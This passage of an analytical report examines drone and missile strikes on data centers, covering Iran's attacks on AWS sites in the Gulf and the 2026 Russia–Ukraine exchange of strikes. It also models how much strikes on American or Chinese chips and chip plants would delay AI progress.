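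Later threats fit an economic motive at least as well as a military one. The Intercept (2026) reported that on March 11 the Tasnim News Agency listed dozens of sites in the region as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure", including data centers owned by Microsoft and Google. On March 31 Iranian state media threatened a list of companies that included Apple and HP, which are better known for phones and printers than for military computing. These were mostly countervalue threats, meant to hurt the other side rather than to disarm it.

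### What the Pentagon runs in the cloud, and where

The American military nevertheless depends heavily on commercial cloud companies. Under a $9 billion contract called the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), the Pentagon buys computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

Much of this computing happens in data centers that ordinary customers cannot use. Microsoft reserves two regions for the Pentagon, with data centers in Des Moines, Iowa, and in northern Virginia. Oracle has Pentagon facilities in Chicago, Phoenix and Virginia. Amazon also has regions for the Pentagon alone but does not disclose their locations. American rules require cloud contractors to keep the military's data inside the United States or on its own bases unless an authorized official makes an exception. The AWS data centers in the Gulf were not on American bases, and Just Security was not aware of any exception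 for them.

Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, said in DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare* that AWS keeps classified and sensitive government operations in the United States. But he said the damaged buildings could have held contractors' data, or military data not used in operations.

Military and civilian computing are not fully separate. Google says the Pentagon uses both Google's public cloud and isolated networks, depending on how sensitive the data is. Lawfare notes that cloud companies may keep military and civilian data on the same machines, separated only by software. An outsider therefore cannot tell from a data center's exterior whether it handles military work.

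Running some military software in the Gulf also avoids the delay of sending data to Virginia and back, which matters when a target may move within minutes. For this reason, an article in Just Security suggests that if any armed forces used the Gulf data centers, they were more likely running AI than storing files. But militaries can also avoid the delay by putting chips on their own bases or aboard weapons, as a later section describes.

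The best-known American system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built for targeting and logistics. AWS hosts it, according to RUSI. Maven incorporates Claude, an AI model from the American company Anthropic. *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers* cites a Washington Post report that the combined system helped select more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, with human analysts checking its output. The military kept using Claude even though the government had just labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over restrictions on the model's use. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had allowed up to six months to phase it out.

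Public accounts do not give the location of the computers that ran Claude for Maven. According to the Georgia Tech article, military requests to Claude usually go to a secure AWS cloud that holds secret government data. If so, the storage rule means the computers were much more likely to be in the United States than in Dubai.

| Work | Probable location | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Banking, payments, delivery apps | AWS regions in the Gulf | Outages after March 1 |
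| Bahrain's government data | Mostly the AWS Bahrain region | AWS publicity, which put the share at around 85 percent |
| Classified and sensitive American military work | United States | Storage rule, and Gorman's account |
| Claude within Maven | Probably the United States | Inference from the storage rule |
| American contractors' data | Perhaps partly the Gulf | Gorman's suggestion |
| Emirati and Bahraini military work | Unknown | No public evidence |

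Israel had less reason to depend on the damaged sites because AWS has a separate region in Israel. Israeli forces have also used servers much farther away. According to Just Security, Israel's intelligence Unit 8200 stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands until Microsoft cut off its access in 2025.

### Whether American operations slowed

Claims that the drones knocked American military functions offline seem to exaggerate more careful statements. They may have come from the IRGC's explanation of the strikes. Fars wrote only that Iran wanted to identify the role of the data centers, but Tom's Hardware reported that the IRGC had targeted Bahrain because AWS hosts American military work there. AWS declined to comment on that claim.

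Another likely origin is Kahn (2026), *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. Kahn writes that the JWCC runs on the same commercial infrastructure that serves banks and ride-hailing apps, and that attacks on commercial data centers "can have immediate military consequences". A reader could easily conclude that Iran's attacks had such consequences. But Kahn also writes that nobody knows whether they affected American military computing, and the point about shared infrastructure overlooks the regions that cloud companies reserve for the Pentagon. Carnegie researcher Sam Winter-Levy told Bisnow that a strike on the data centers could be militarily disruptive if they were helping with intelligence or targeting.

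Just Security and The Intercept found no public information that the attacks had affected American, Israeli or Gulf state operations, but officials have disclosed little. When DefenseScoop asked AWS whether the three facilities held American government or military work, AWS referred it to the company's public updates. The Pentagon did not immediately reply.

Such silence proves little, because a government at war would try to hide a successful attack on its targeting system. DW reports that the investigative group Bellingcat found signs that Emirati authorities had repeatedly downplayed or distorted the impact of Iranian drone strikes.

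The pace of American strikes would be better evidence, but public data on it is limited. The figure of more than 1,000 targets covers the war's first 24 hours, which ended on March 1, around the time the drones hit or before. It can serve as a baseline, but accounts of the attacks include no comparable count for the following days. A decline would also have been hard to interpret, because air forces usually begin a war with targets they have studied for months. The number would probably fall after the first day even if every computer kept working.

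Indirect evidence suggests that the campaign continued without serious interruption. In the launch counts from This is Beirut cited earlier, Iranian missile fire at Israel fell sharply over the first three days, which would be surprising if American and Israeli forces had suddenly lost the ability to find launchers. But Iran may have been saving missiles, and Israeli forces were finding some of the launchers.

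Losing Maven could have greatly slowed American targeting. In exercises, the system reportedly cut the targeting process from 12 hours to under a minute and let 20 people do work that had previously needed 2,000. But the United States would not have lost the same proportion of its striking power, because it would still have had its aircraft, bombs and existing target lists. On many days, the number of available aircraft might have limited its strikes more than the speed of its analysts.

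The attacks probably removed almost none of America's ability to strike Iran, so d was close to zero. This estimate rests mainly on evidence that the important systems were in the United States, beyond the reach of Iran's drones. The attacks could still have inconvenienced contractors or support staff.

### How copying work elsewhere lowers d

Even if some military software had been running in the Gulf, AWS could have restarted it in another region, a process called failover. On March 3 AWS was already advising customers to back up their data and move their work to the United States, Europe or Asia.

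A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let a be the share of a force's striking power that depends on cloud computing, x the share of that computing an attack stops, and r the share of the stopped work that the operator restarts elsewhere in time to matter. Then

d = a × x × (1 − r).

If a is 0.3 and x is 0.5, both invented numbers, then d is 0.15 with no failover. If the operator quickly restarts 90 percent of the lost work, d falls to 0.015. In the earlier game between two states with exposed data centers, that drop would raise the level of suspicion at which striking first becomes worthwhile from about 28 percent to about 90 percent. Moving software between regions might therefore improve crisis stability as much as protecting the buildings.

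Failover needs spare capacity, which helps explain why the UAE region failed. If three equal zones share the work and one fails, the other two can carry everything only if each was at most two-thirds busy. If two fail, the last zone can manage only if each was at most one-third busy, and few companies would leave that much equipment idle. Spreading the load across regions requires much less spare capacity. If all 39 AWS regions were the same size, AWS could lose two and still do all its work if each was at most about 95 percent busy. Real regions differ in size, and spare AI chips may be scarcer than spare ordinary servers.

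Data is harder to protect than computing capacity. AWS can start a program on another machine in minutes, but it can't copy a file from a burned disk. Customers who kept backups in another region could resume work after the attacks, while those who relied on one UAE zone or on Bahrain alone lost their data permanently. A military AI system would have the same problem, since a copy of Claude in Virginia would be little use to an analyst whose surveillance images existed only in Dubai.

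The delay between the two zone failures also gave AWS time to adapt, as the Allied pause after Schweinfurt did for Germany. According to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, AWS began urging customers in Bahrain to leave after the first zone failed in March, and most did so before the second failed in April. If Iran had disabled both zones on the same day, many more customers would probably have lost data.

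Failover also depends on the links between data centers. Gorman warned that few fiber routes and undersea cables connect the Gulf to other regions, so an attack on them could make it hard to move computing work out of the region. Seventeen cables pass through the Red Sea, and they carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. Damage to those cables would affect a Gulf state trying to reach its backups in Europe more than an American system running in Virginia.

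Some governments don't let their data leave the country, usually to keep control of it. RUSI's analysts argue that the attacks weaken the case for such rules, since the customers who fared best were those who could move their work abroad. Armed forces face a similar problem because they cannot legally move classified work to spare machines at unapproved sites. An attacker able to reach the approved sites could achieve a much higher x than Iran did.

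When military data is also stored elsewhere, destroying one data center brings little military advantage, according to an article in Just Security. This makes the attack harder to justify legally, because the law of armed conflict weighs the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. The United States and Israel generally regard a whole building as a lawful target once it serves a military purpose, while the International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must also count damage to the building's civilian parts. Under the Red Cross view, it would be very hard to defend a strike that ruined a bank's records to destroy one of five copies of a military file.

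An attacker also has more trouble estimating d because work can move easily between data centers. Cloud companies do not publish which customers use which buildings, and a military program that ran in one region yesterday may run in another today. A cautious government would conclude that it could not count on disarming a rival by striking data centers. Iran probably wanted mainly to cause economic pain, which does not require an estimate of d.

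### Building in the Gulf after the attacks

The attacks have affected plans for much larger data centers nearby. In 2025 the UAE and American companies announced a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi covering ten square miles. The Emirati company G42 leads the project. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt AI cluster that will cost $30 billion and involves OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia, among others.

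In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target. The video included a map purporting to show the site, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has also attacked.

By September the Emirati authorities were quietly rethinking the campus, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Four people familiar with the plans said the campus would probably become a network of data centers around the country. NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* lists other measures under consideration, including missile interceptors, jamming equipment and blast-resistant concrete. Facilities for military and other highly sensitive data might be built underground or inside mountains.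 G42 said work was progressing as planned, and construction of the first phase is expected to continue.

A builder of underground shelters told Semafor (*Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*) that his facilities cost about twice as much as building above ground, not counting power, cooling and servers. Splitting up the campus would prevent any single attack from destroying most of it. This suits inference but could hamper training, because the chips in a training cluster have to work in step. Moving military work into a few mountain sites would make it harder to destroy but easier to single out.

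Investors have reacted less strongly than early headlines suggested. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) reported in March that businesses would probably store data in more places, which would benefit Europe, but that the UAE would stay active in AI. The Middle East Institute argues that Iran failed to scare investors away, and counts eight to ten gigawatts of AI capacity in Emirati, Saudi and Qatari plans. But plans are weaker evidence than finished buildings, and the UAE's revisions suggest its officials took the threat seriously.

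According to The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, the campus has stopped using the Stargate name for its first phase. The change may have little to do with Iran, because OpenAI has also pulled back from Stargate sites in other countries and dropped the name from newer projects.

Iran has begun to use threats against the data centers as leverage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that in October Iran's security chief warned that the data centers and their undersea cables would be targets if fighting resumed. AWS's data centers in the Gulf had not deterred the United States from attacking in February, but Iran had not yet shown that it would bomb data centers, and the buildings at risk were worth far less than a finished Stargate UAE. As the new campus grows, ignoring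 Iran's threat to destroy it will risk a greater loss. The UAE can reduce that leverage by spreading the campus across separate sites, but the missiles and aircraft that might deter Iran from attacking it are elsewhere.

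## Russia and Ukraine strike each other's data centers

In September 2026, about six months after Iran's attacks on Amazon in the Gulf, Russia began a campaign against data centers in Ukraine. Ukraine responded in October with drone attacks on data centers in Russia. Each country could reach the other's sites, so this exchange is the closest case so far to the mutual exposure that MAIM relies on. The match is only partial because the two countries had been fighting a full-scale war since 2022, and most of the Ukrainian sites were ordinary hosting and telecommunications facilities.

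### Russia's campaign

On September 23 a Russian attack damaged a data center in Kyiv that held equipment for the internet provider UTELS. Around 100,000 households had trouble getting online, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow*. The campaign may have started earlier, since Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026) dates the first Russian strikes to mid-September.

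CNews (2026), a Russian technology news site, lists data centers of five companies among September's targets: De Novo, New-Telco, United DC, Vodafone and Omega Telecom. Russian forces also hit an office of the mobile operator Kyivstar. Russia's Defense Ministry gave military reasons for its choices, claiming, for example, that New-Telco handled internet traffic for Ukraine's defense ministry and that United DC carried the international communications of Ukraine's intelligence services.

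Tetiana Trach, who studies Russia at the Institute for the Study of War, sees a broader purpose. She told The Kyiv Independent that Russia's offensives in 2026 had failed and that Moscow was looking for new ways to damage Ukraine's economy and make civilian life harder. Both explanations could be true, because a company that connects an army to the internet usually connects households too.

If the ministry's claims were true, the strikes should have weakened Ukraine's forces to some degree, since drone crews need intelligence to choose targets. Any such effect was too small to stop Ukraine from retaliating. Ukrainian drones began hitting data centers in Russia fifteen days after the attack on the UTELS equipment.

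### Ukraine's reply

The main target was Yandex, a company that provides much of Russia's web search, cloud computing, taxi booking and online shopping. *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) collects the company's statements about its three sites. The table combines those statements with accounts from the owners of the other data centers, as reported in The Kyiv Independent.

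| Date in October | Site | Owner | What the owner reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Sasovo, Ryazan region | Yandex | Operations stopped completely |
| 9 | Kaluga | Yandex | Part of the site out of action |
| 11 | Vladimir | Yandex | Site completely offline |
| 14 | Balakovo, Saratov region | Sberbank, Russia's largest bank | Services normal |
| 18 | Leningrad region | VK, a social media company | Services operational, though users reported disruptions |

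TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* reports that Ukraine hit about five data centers belonging to these companies, while LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reports strikes on six of their 12 large data centers. Ukrainian drones also attacked a site linked to Russia's Federal Tax Service, according to UA.News' *Rosja planuje umieścić centra danych pod ziemią z powodu ataków ukraińskich dronów*.

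Unlike the other attacks, the one at Balakovo hit a data center that Sberbank was still building. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* calls it the country's biggest, but the bank did not yet need it to run its services. The strike therefore mainly reduced Russia's future capacity, as a preventive denial strike would.

The attacks on Yandex had more immediate effects. Russians could not pay for purchases, order taxis or reach their own files, and some arbitration courts reportedly postponed hearings. One monitoring service logged 58,268 complaints in a day after the first strike, according to The Free Press Journal. Yandex taxi users also complained in Armenia, Belarus, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Serbia, none of which was a party to the war.

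Yandex coped with the first strike much better than with the next two. After Sasovo burned, the company said its main consumer services were working and advised cloud customers to switch to other zones. Widespread outages came over the following weekend. Yandex had practiced for the loss of one of its six data centers, according to *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News, but drones hit three within four days. Six equal sites can absorb the loss of one if each uses at most 83 percent of its capacity, but they can absorb the complete loss of three only if each uses at most half.

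Even so, Yandex restored most of its key cloud services within days using other data centers. It eventually recovered 97.16 percent of the customer data the strikes affected. The other 2.84 percent is permanently lost, partly because customers had not backed it up on Yandex's platform. Customers who had used the company's backup tools lost nothing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*.

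### The three supercomputers

Yandex trains its AI model, YandexGPT, on three supercomputers. Two, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, were at Sasovo, and the third, Galushkin, was at Vladimir. They use American-designed Nvidia A100 chips, which are hard for Russia to replace under sanctions.

Many observers assumed that Ukraine had wrecked them. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads the Internet Protection Society, a Russian activist group, told the Associated Press that it was hard to expect anything to be left intact, because soot ruins electronics. He doubted that Russia could finish the repairs within a year, if at all. The Council on Foreign Relations also expected the strikes to set back Russian AI, because the A100s would be hard to replace.

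On October 26 Yandex contradicted these assessments. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), the company said that all three supercomputers had survived undamaged, that it had already moved them, and that they would soon be training language models again. CNews noted that Yandex gave no restart date.

This account comes from Yandex itself, which has good reason to reassure customers and investors, and no independent inspection has confirmed it. But it could be true, because a data center can lose its power supply, cooling and some of its halls without losing every server, much as machine tools survived in the wrecked buildings at Schweinfurt. Yandex also admitted to losing customer data, so it has not denied all lasting damage. The safest conclusion is that Ukraine interrupted the training of Yandex's models for at least several weeks, and that nobody outside the company knows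 whether many of the chips were destroyed.

The machines also ranked lower than some reports suggested. The Associated Press reported that the most powerful of them ranked 19th in the world, but that was its position in November 2021. By June 2026 it had fallen to 101st, and the other two to 134th and 161st. The three machines work independently, so losing one would not have stopped the others.

Yandex uses some of the same servers for training and inference. One of its executives told Forbes that an automatic system reassigns these servers each evening, so that they answer users' requests by day and train models at night. If Yandex loses some of them, it can therefore keep its chatbot running by postponing training.

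The strikes' effect on Russian AI is uncertain. Kurir's *PUTINOV VELIKI PLAN DOŽIVEO TEŽAK UDARAC!*, a Serbian summary of a Moscow Times article, says the sites Ukraine hit in October held about 11 percent of Russia's data-center capacity and that full repairs could take up to six months. The original article, *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026), says Russia's AI industry was already short of chips and electricity. Sberbank puts Russian developers six to nine months behind their American and Chinese counterparts, while a university close to the Kremlin has put the gap at three to five years. On either estimate, Russia was too far behind for the strikes to have stopped a bid for AI dominance.

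### What both sides could still do

The strikes did not stop either country from attacking the other. During the night before October 19, the day after the attack on VK, a Russian ballistic missile destroyed a Kyiv data center belonging to Datagroup. The company said it could not restore the site, according to Racurs, a Ukrainian news site. Sputnik's *Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (2026), a Russian state media tally of Defense Ministry claims, lists strikes on five data centers on six occasions in October.

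The ministry then claimed a strike on MKM Telecom's servers on November 22, according to the Russian news agency Interfax. TASS's *IN BRIEF* reports another claimed strike, on a data center in Dnipro, on December 2. Xinhua reported that the ministry claimed a hit in the Kyiv region a day later. These claims need caution. The regional governor's morning report after the Dnipro attack mentioned damage to an office building but no data center, and 7info, a Russian regional site, found no independent confirmation that the two were the same place. But Datagroup's own statement confirms that Russia could still destroy data centers after Ukraine had begun hitting Russian ones.

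Ukraine also kept attacking. Russia claimed to have shot down 1,017 Ukrainian drones on the night of November 29, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia claims over 1,000 Ukrainian drones downed in one night*. The New York Times, cited in the same article, counted 40 Ukrainian hits on oil and military-industrial sites in 50 days, a record for the war.

These figures do not show how the data-center strikes affected either side's rate of fire. Accounts of the exchange do not compare launches in the weeks before and after the strikes. Even if they did, other causes would be hard to exclude, because Ukraine was building more drones and Russia was stepping up its attacks on the power grid as winter approached and Ukraine ran short of Patriot interceptors. The general increase in attacks could have hidden a small loss of Russian striking power, but probably not a large one.

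The formula from the Gulf case, d = a × x × (1 − r), gives a rough estimate of how much striking power Russia lost. Suppose that 30 percent of that power depended on cloud computing, which is an invented and probably generous figure. If the strikes stopped 11 percent of that computing and Russia restarted none of it elsewhere, it would have lost about 3 percent of its striking power. The loss would be larger if the armed forces had depended especially on the damaged sites. LB.ua writes that Russian data centers coordinate military supplies and process intelligence, so destroying servers causes chaos behind the front, but it does not name a unit or operation that suffered.

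Samuel Bendett, an expert on Russian military technology at two American research organizations, expects a slower effect. Russia's military AI programs have traditionally been separate from commercial ones, but the two share some computing resources, advanced chips and civilian specialists. Russia had also announced plans to give developers data from drone attacks to train AI models. If the loss of computing delays those models, the damage will resemble Germany's shortage of bearings in the Second World War more than its shortage of fuel.

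Ukraine's other attacks in the same days look more like attempts to reduce Russia's ability to strike. On October 9, when drones reached Kaluga and Ukraine's military announced several other strikes, Ukraine also reported hitting a research institute for missile launch facilities and a plant that makes fuel components for Kh-55 and Kh-101 cruise missiles. Those attacks could raise d, though slowly if Russia has fuel and missiles in stock. If Ukraine had mainly wanted to disarm Russia, it would have had little reason to use drones against a taxi app.

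### Did the bots go quiet?

For a few days, Ukraine's drone strikes on Yandex data centers seemed to have weakened one form of Russian retaliation, its online influence operations. Users of the social network X reported that automated accounts had gone quiet after the strikes, especially ones that favored Russia, Donald Trump or the German party AfD. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, also suggested that bot activity had declined.

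Later evidence mostly contradicted this. The internet company Cloudflare reportedly found that many bots had moved to other hosts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services*. A widely shared chart about the AfD contained clear errors, and a German technology outlet found that online discussion of all parties had dropped. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia*, which summarizes a Politico article, says independent researchers found no evidence that the strikes had directly disrupted Russian disinformation campaigns.

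Part of the confusion may come from the word "bot", which can mean either a fake account that posts propaganda or a harmless program that visits web pages to update a search engine. The journalist Ilya Lozovsky argued that Yandex's legitimate web crawlers and search functions had declined more than the bots people were worried about. Automated traffic from Russia could therefore fall even if no propaganda accounts were lost.

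The claim has some basis. Analysts at CAT-UA, a Ukrainian group, recorded less activity from networks that spread messages against mobilization and demanded Zelensky's resignation, according to LB.ua. This finding is narrower than a collapse of Russian bots, and it doesn't show how long the drop lasted. Posting slogans takes little computing power, so an operator who loses one server can quickly rent another. In the formula, r is close to 1 for this kind of work, so even a very destructive strike removes little of it for long.

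### Why Ukraine had less to lose

Ukraine began moving important government data abroad in 2022 and now keeps critical data on servers in allied European countries. Much of its digital infrastructure runs on Amazon's cloud, so operators can shift a service to another country when a Russian missile hits a local data center. Storing data abroad also protects it because Russia could not bomb those servers without attacking a state that is not a party to the war.

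Ukraine's remaining digital infrastructure is widely scattered. Bendett estimated that Russia would have to strike a hundred sites continuously to knock out the country's internet. Anatolii Frolenkov, who represents an internet exchange point, expected slower connections and outages lasting a couple of hours, but no complete shutdown. On September 25, after the first attacks, Zelensky announced better protection for data centers, and Ukraine's digital minister told Reuters that the country was moving digital infrastructure underground.

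Russia had done the opposite by requiring companies to store their data inside the country. A former head of Yandex's Ukrainian business estimated that around 80 percent of Russia's data centers are in and around Moscow, while Kurir reports the same share for Moscow and St. Petersburg combined. The Yandex strikes were outside the capital, but they affected the whole country because so many services depended on a few buildings. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consulting firm Eurasia Group, called Yandex's sites "an excellent target" for this reason.

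Ukraine's precautions did not protect everyone. A company that kept its only servers at Datagroup's building lost them, just as Amazon's customers in Bahrain lost data they had stored nowhere else. Ukraine also depends on Amazon, an American company, and on the cables that lead to Amazon's data centers. But because of these precautions, Russia stood to lose much more than Ukraine from a prolonged exchange, even though each country could damage the other's data centers.

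### Answering in kind

On the day of the Sasovo strike, Zelensky said that Ukraine always responds "in mirror-like fashion", though he did not explicitly claim the attack. According to an Armenian version of a Politico article, published on mitk.am, an unnamed senior official familiar with the operation said the Ukrainians wanted to show Russia that both sides could play this game.

Ukraine made that message hard to miss by striking data centers in return. It was already bombing Russian refineries and online retailers' warehouses, so Moscow would have learned nothing about data centers from another refinery strike. Russia's September strikes had caused local outages, but Ukraine's did more damage, disrupting services across Russia and beyond.

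Ukraine also had time to choose its reply, because waiting two weeks did not put the drones it used at greater risk. It launched them from sites that the Russian strikes had not hit, and some Ukrainian drones carry their own AI chips, as a later section describes.

The law of armed conflict tests each target separately, so a strike is not lawful just because it answers a strike on the same kind of target. Kubo Mačák, an expert in that law, told Politico that a data center is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A data center that stores military intelligence or runs military AI tools could qualify. Hosting propaganda bots would not be enough, so the popular justification for the Yandex strikes would fail even if the bots had stopped posting. Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI thought the strikes probably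 broke the law. Russia's stated reasons for its own strikes come closer to meeting Mačák's test, but only if they are true, and an attacker must still weigh the harm to civilians.

### Why exposure did not deter Russia

Russia struck first although it had more to lose. Its leaders knew that Ukrainian drones could reach far into the country. In August, before the campaign began, President Vladimir Putin had authorized the state to take over critical infrastructure whose owners had not protected it well enough against drones.

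A pro-war Russian blogger who writes as Art Jockey claimed that both countries had treated data centers as an informal red line until Putin chose to cross it. If he is right, mutual vulnerability may have restrained both sides for more than four years before it failed. But one blogger's account is weak evidence of a tacit agreement, and other explanations fit the same facts. Ukraine may have lacked enough long-range drones until recently, or both sides may have had better targets.

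Experts disagree about what Russia expected. Trach thinks Russia appears willing to accept the risk to its data centers, which would mean it understood the threat and decided the risk was worth taking. Bendett thinks the Russians did not expect the exchange to go "that far, that fast." In that case, the threat failed because Russia underestimated it, a familiar danger with any untested deterrent.

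The war itself may also explain why the threat was weak. Retaliation deters an attacker only through harm that it could otherwise avoid, and Ukraine was going to attack Russia anyway. Let H₀ be the harm the victim will do if the attacker leaves its data centers alone, and H₁ the harm it will do if the attacker strikes them. The strike pays if

B > H₁ − H₀.

Suppose that Ukraine's drones do 100 units of harm a month to Russian refineries and warehouses. After a Russian strike on its data centers, Ukraine redirects a fifth of those drones to Russian data centers, where each does one and a half times as much harm. The monthly total rises to 80 + 30 = 110 units. Russia's data centers suffer 30 units of harm, but the strike has made Russia only 10 units worse off, because the same drones would otherwise have hit refineries and warehouses. If Russia's leaders think there is an even chance that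 Ukraine will attack data centers anyway, the expected added harm from striking first falls to 5 units.

These numbers are invented, and they assume that Ukraine has a fixed drone supply. The harm to Russia would be greater if its strikes led Ukraine to build more drones or drop some other restraint. But the general point holds for any two states that are already bombing each other. In peacetime H₀ is zero, so an attacker must count all the harm from retaliation, including retaliation by other means. Russia's decision is therefore poor evidence that mutual exposure would fail between two great powers at peace, but better evidence that an understanding to spare data centers may not last once a war has begun.

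Ukraine's retaliation did not restore restraint either. Russia destroyed Datagroup's site after Ukraine had hit five Russian data centers, and its reported strikes continued into December. The reported Ukrainian strikes on data centers date from October, although Ukraine kept attacking refineries and arms plants. By then Russia may have felt that it had already suffered the retaliation it had to fear. A threat to retaliate loses some of its force once it has been carried out, unless the victim can credibly threaten to do more. Art Jockey described one such possibility, warning that disabling Sberbank's main services could cause panic and mass withdrawals.

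### Moving out of range

Russia responded by trying to limit the damage from strikes on its data centers. In late October its digital ministry advised owners of strategically important data centers to put them underground, in rock or in bunkers, and to keep backup copies of their data. The governor of Kemerovo, a coal region in Siberia, suggested using exhausted open-pit mines. Yandex turned on backups by default for new virtual machines in its cloud and opened another zone at a secret location.

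Putin also signed a decree that requires owners of private data centers to reserve 10 percent of their capacity to keep the country's IT infrastructure running, according to Ekonomichna Pravda, a Ukrainian business news site. The October strikes hit about the same share of national capacity. Like Germany's power to take nitrogen from farmers, the decree lets the government protect work it considers essential by leaving less for other users.

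Many companies would prefer to move their computing abroad, as Ukraine did, and some have begun. A cloud executive told Kommersant that interest in Kazakhstan had increased. Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, wants companies to put their computing underground in Russia instead. Building underground costs 30 to 40 percent more, and experts expect Russia to have only five to ten such data centers by 2031, each of 5 to 10 megawatts. Together they would provide at most 100 megawatts, compared with the 63 megawatts that the Kaluga site Ukraine hit on October 9 was designed for.

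## A model of strikes on American and Chinese compute

Ukraine's October strikes hit about a tenth of the data-center capacity of a country that was already well behind in AI. A government that wanted to keep the United States or China from reaching superintelligence would have to destroy far more, and would want to know how long the destruction would delay its rival. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists among its open research questions how effective sabotage would be and how long a state would need to build a data center or make its own chips.

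*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, a 2026 study posted on the online forum LessWrong, estimates that even very large attacks would delay either country by only a few years, and that a determined government could recover much of that time by pooling its surviving chips.

### How the model measures delay

The author first chooses a milestone, such as a superhuman AI researcher or a superintelligence, and sets the amount of "effective compute" a developer would need to reach it. Effective compute combines the number and speed of the chips with the efficiency of the software. If a new training method halves the computing required for a given result, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute. The author expects hardware to increase effective compute at most about a thousandfold by 2030, so much of the progress in the model comes from software.

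The model takes the growth of the world's AI compute from a forecast by Romeo Dean. It takes the American share, and the way each country's chips are spread across sites, from datasets by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chips and data centers. Other estimates give China about 14 percent of the world total, but the model lowers this to 9 percent by the time of the strike because the United States may have closed off some imports, smuggling and remote rental. Software progress follows a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which researchers with more chips find improvements faster.

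A simulated strike removes chips from this timeline. The delay is how much later the country reaches the milestone than it would have without the strike.

| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Effect on the timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, data centers | 50 to 90 percent of existing compute | Very little delay |
| Minimal, supply chain | The plants that make and package advanced chips | Peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the strike comes early |
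| Medium | Data centers and chip plants together | Peak delay not much longer, but later strikes still work |
| Maximal | Both, and then 90 percent of new compute every month | Much longer delay |

In these scenarios, a strike in the last year before superintelligence never delayed it by more than three years. Across all the cases, the author suggests thinking of strikes as a delay of roughly one to five years.

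LessWrong does not peer-review posts, and these results depend on one author's choices about several uncertain forecasts. But the author published the code and an interactive version, so skeptics can change the assumptions. Delaney, who has tried to estimate whether MAIM would work, mentored the project, and Adam Khoja, who has defended MAIM, commented on it. The study's findings about which assumptions matter deserve more weight than its exact numbers.

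### Why new chips wash out the damage

Destroying most of a country's chips achieves so little in the model because the country was about to install many more. A calculation by hand shows the effect. Suppose that a country's compute doubles every year and equals 1 on the day of the strike. Without a strike it would reach 2^t after t years, so it plans to add 2^t − 1. If the strike destroys 90 percent of the stock and the additions arrive as planned, the country has

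0.1 + (2^t − 1) = 2^t − 0.9.

The stock is back to 1 when 2^t equals 1.9, which takes about 11 months. It is still 0.9 below where it would have been without the strike, but that gap matters less over time because it stays the same size while the stock grows. The country reaches four times its original stock only three and a half months late.

Recovery takes much longer if the additions fall. A country that can only repeat the previous year's addition of 0.5 needs 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8 years. If it has to grow from what survived, perhaps because revenue from existing data centers was paying for new ones, its stock doubles each year from 0.1, so it needs about 3.3 years to get back to 1 and stays that far behind schedule.

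The small delays in the study depend on construction continuing on schedule. The author admits that this is doubtful, since investors and insurers are "pretty averse to building billion dollar test targets", and says the results apply to a government that will pay whatever is needed. The American government could probably find the money, but it would find it harder to replace specialized builders who refused to work at a site that might be bombed again.

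Compute has grown fast in peacetime. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. At these rates, a country would replace its losses in less than a year if the attack did not change its plans.

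### Hitting the chip plants

An attacker can avoid this problem by destroying the factories that would supply the replacements. Very few plants make the most advanced chips or package processors together with memory. The author thinks destroying them would remove more than 90 percent of future compute for years. To limit the number of countries involved, the model covers only the plants of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of America's AI chips, and SMIC, its main Chinese competitor.

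Replacing TSMC's plants would be much harder than repairing the bearing works at Schweinfurt. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains that TSMC relies on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML has ever made.

The same arithmetic shows when each target is worth hitting. The table leaves out software and assumes that compute would otherwise double every year, that a strike on data centers destroys 90 percent of existing compute, and that a strike on chip plants permanently removes 90 percent of planned additions.

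| Compute needed, as a multiple of the stock before the strike | Delay from hitting data centers | Delay from hitting chip plants | Delay from hitting both | Delay if the attacker also destroys 90% of new chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 years | None | 3.3 years | 6.5 years |
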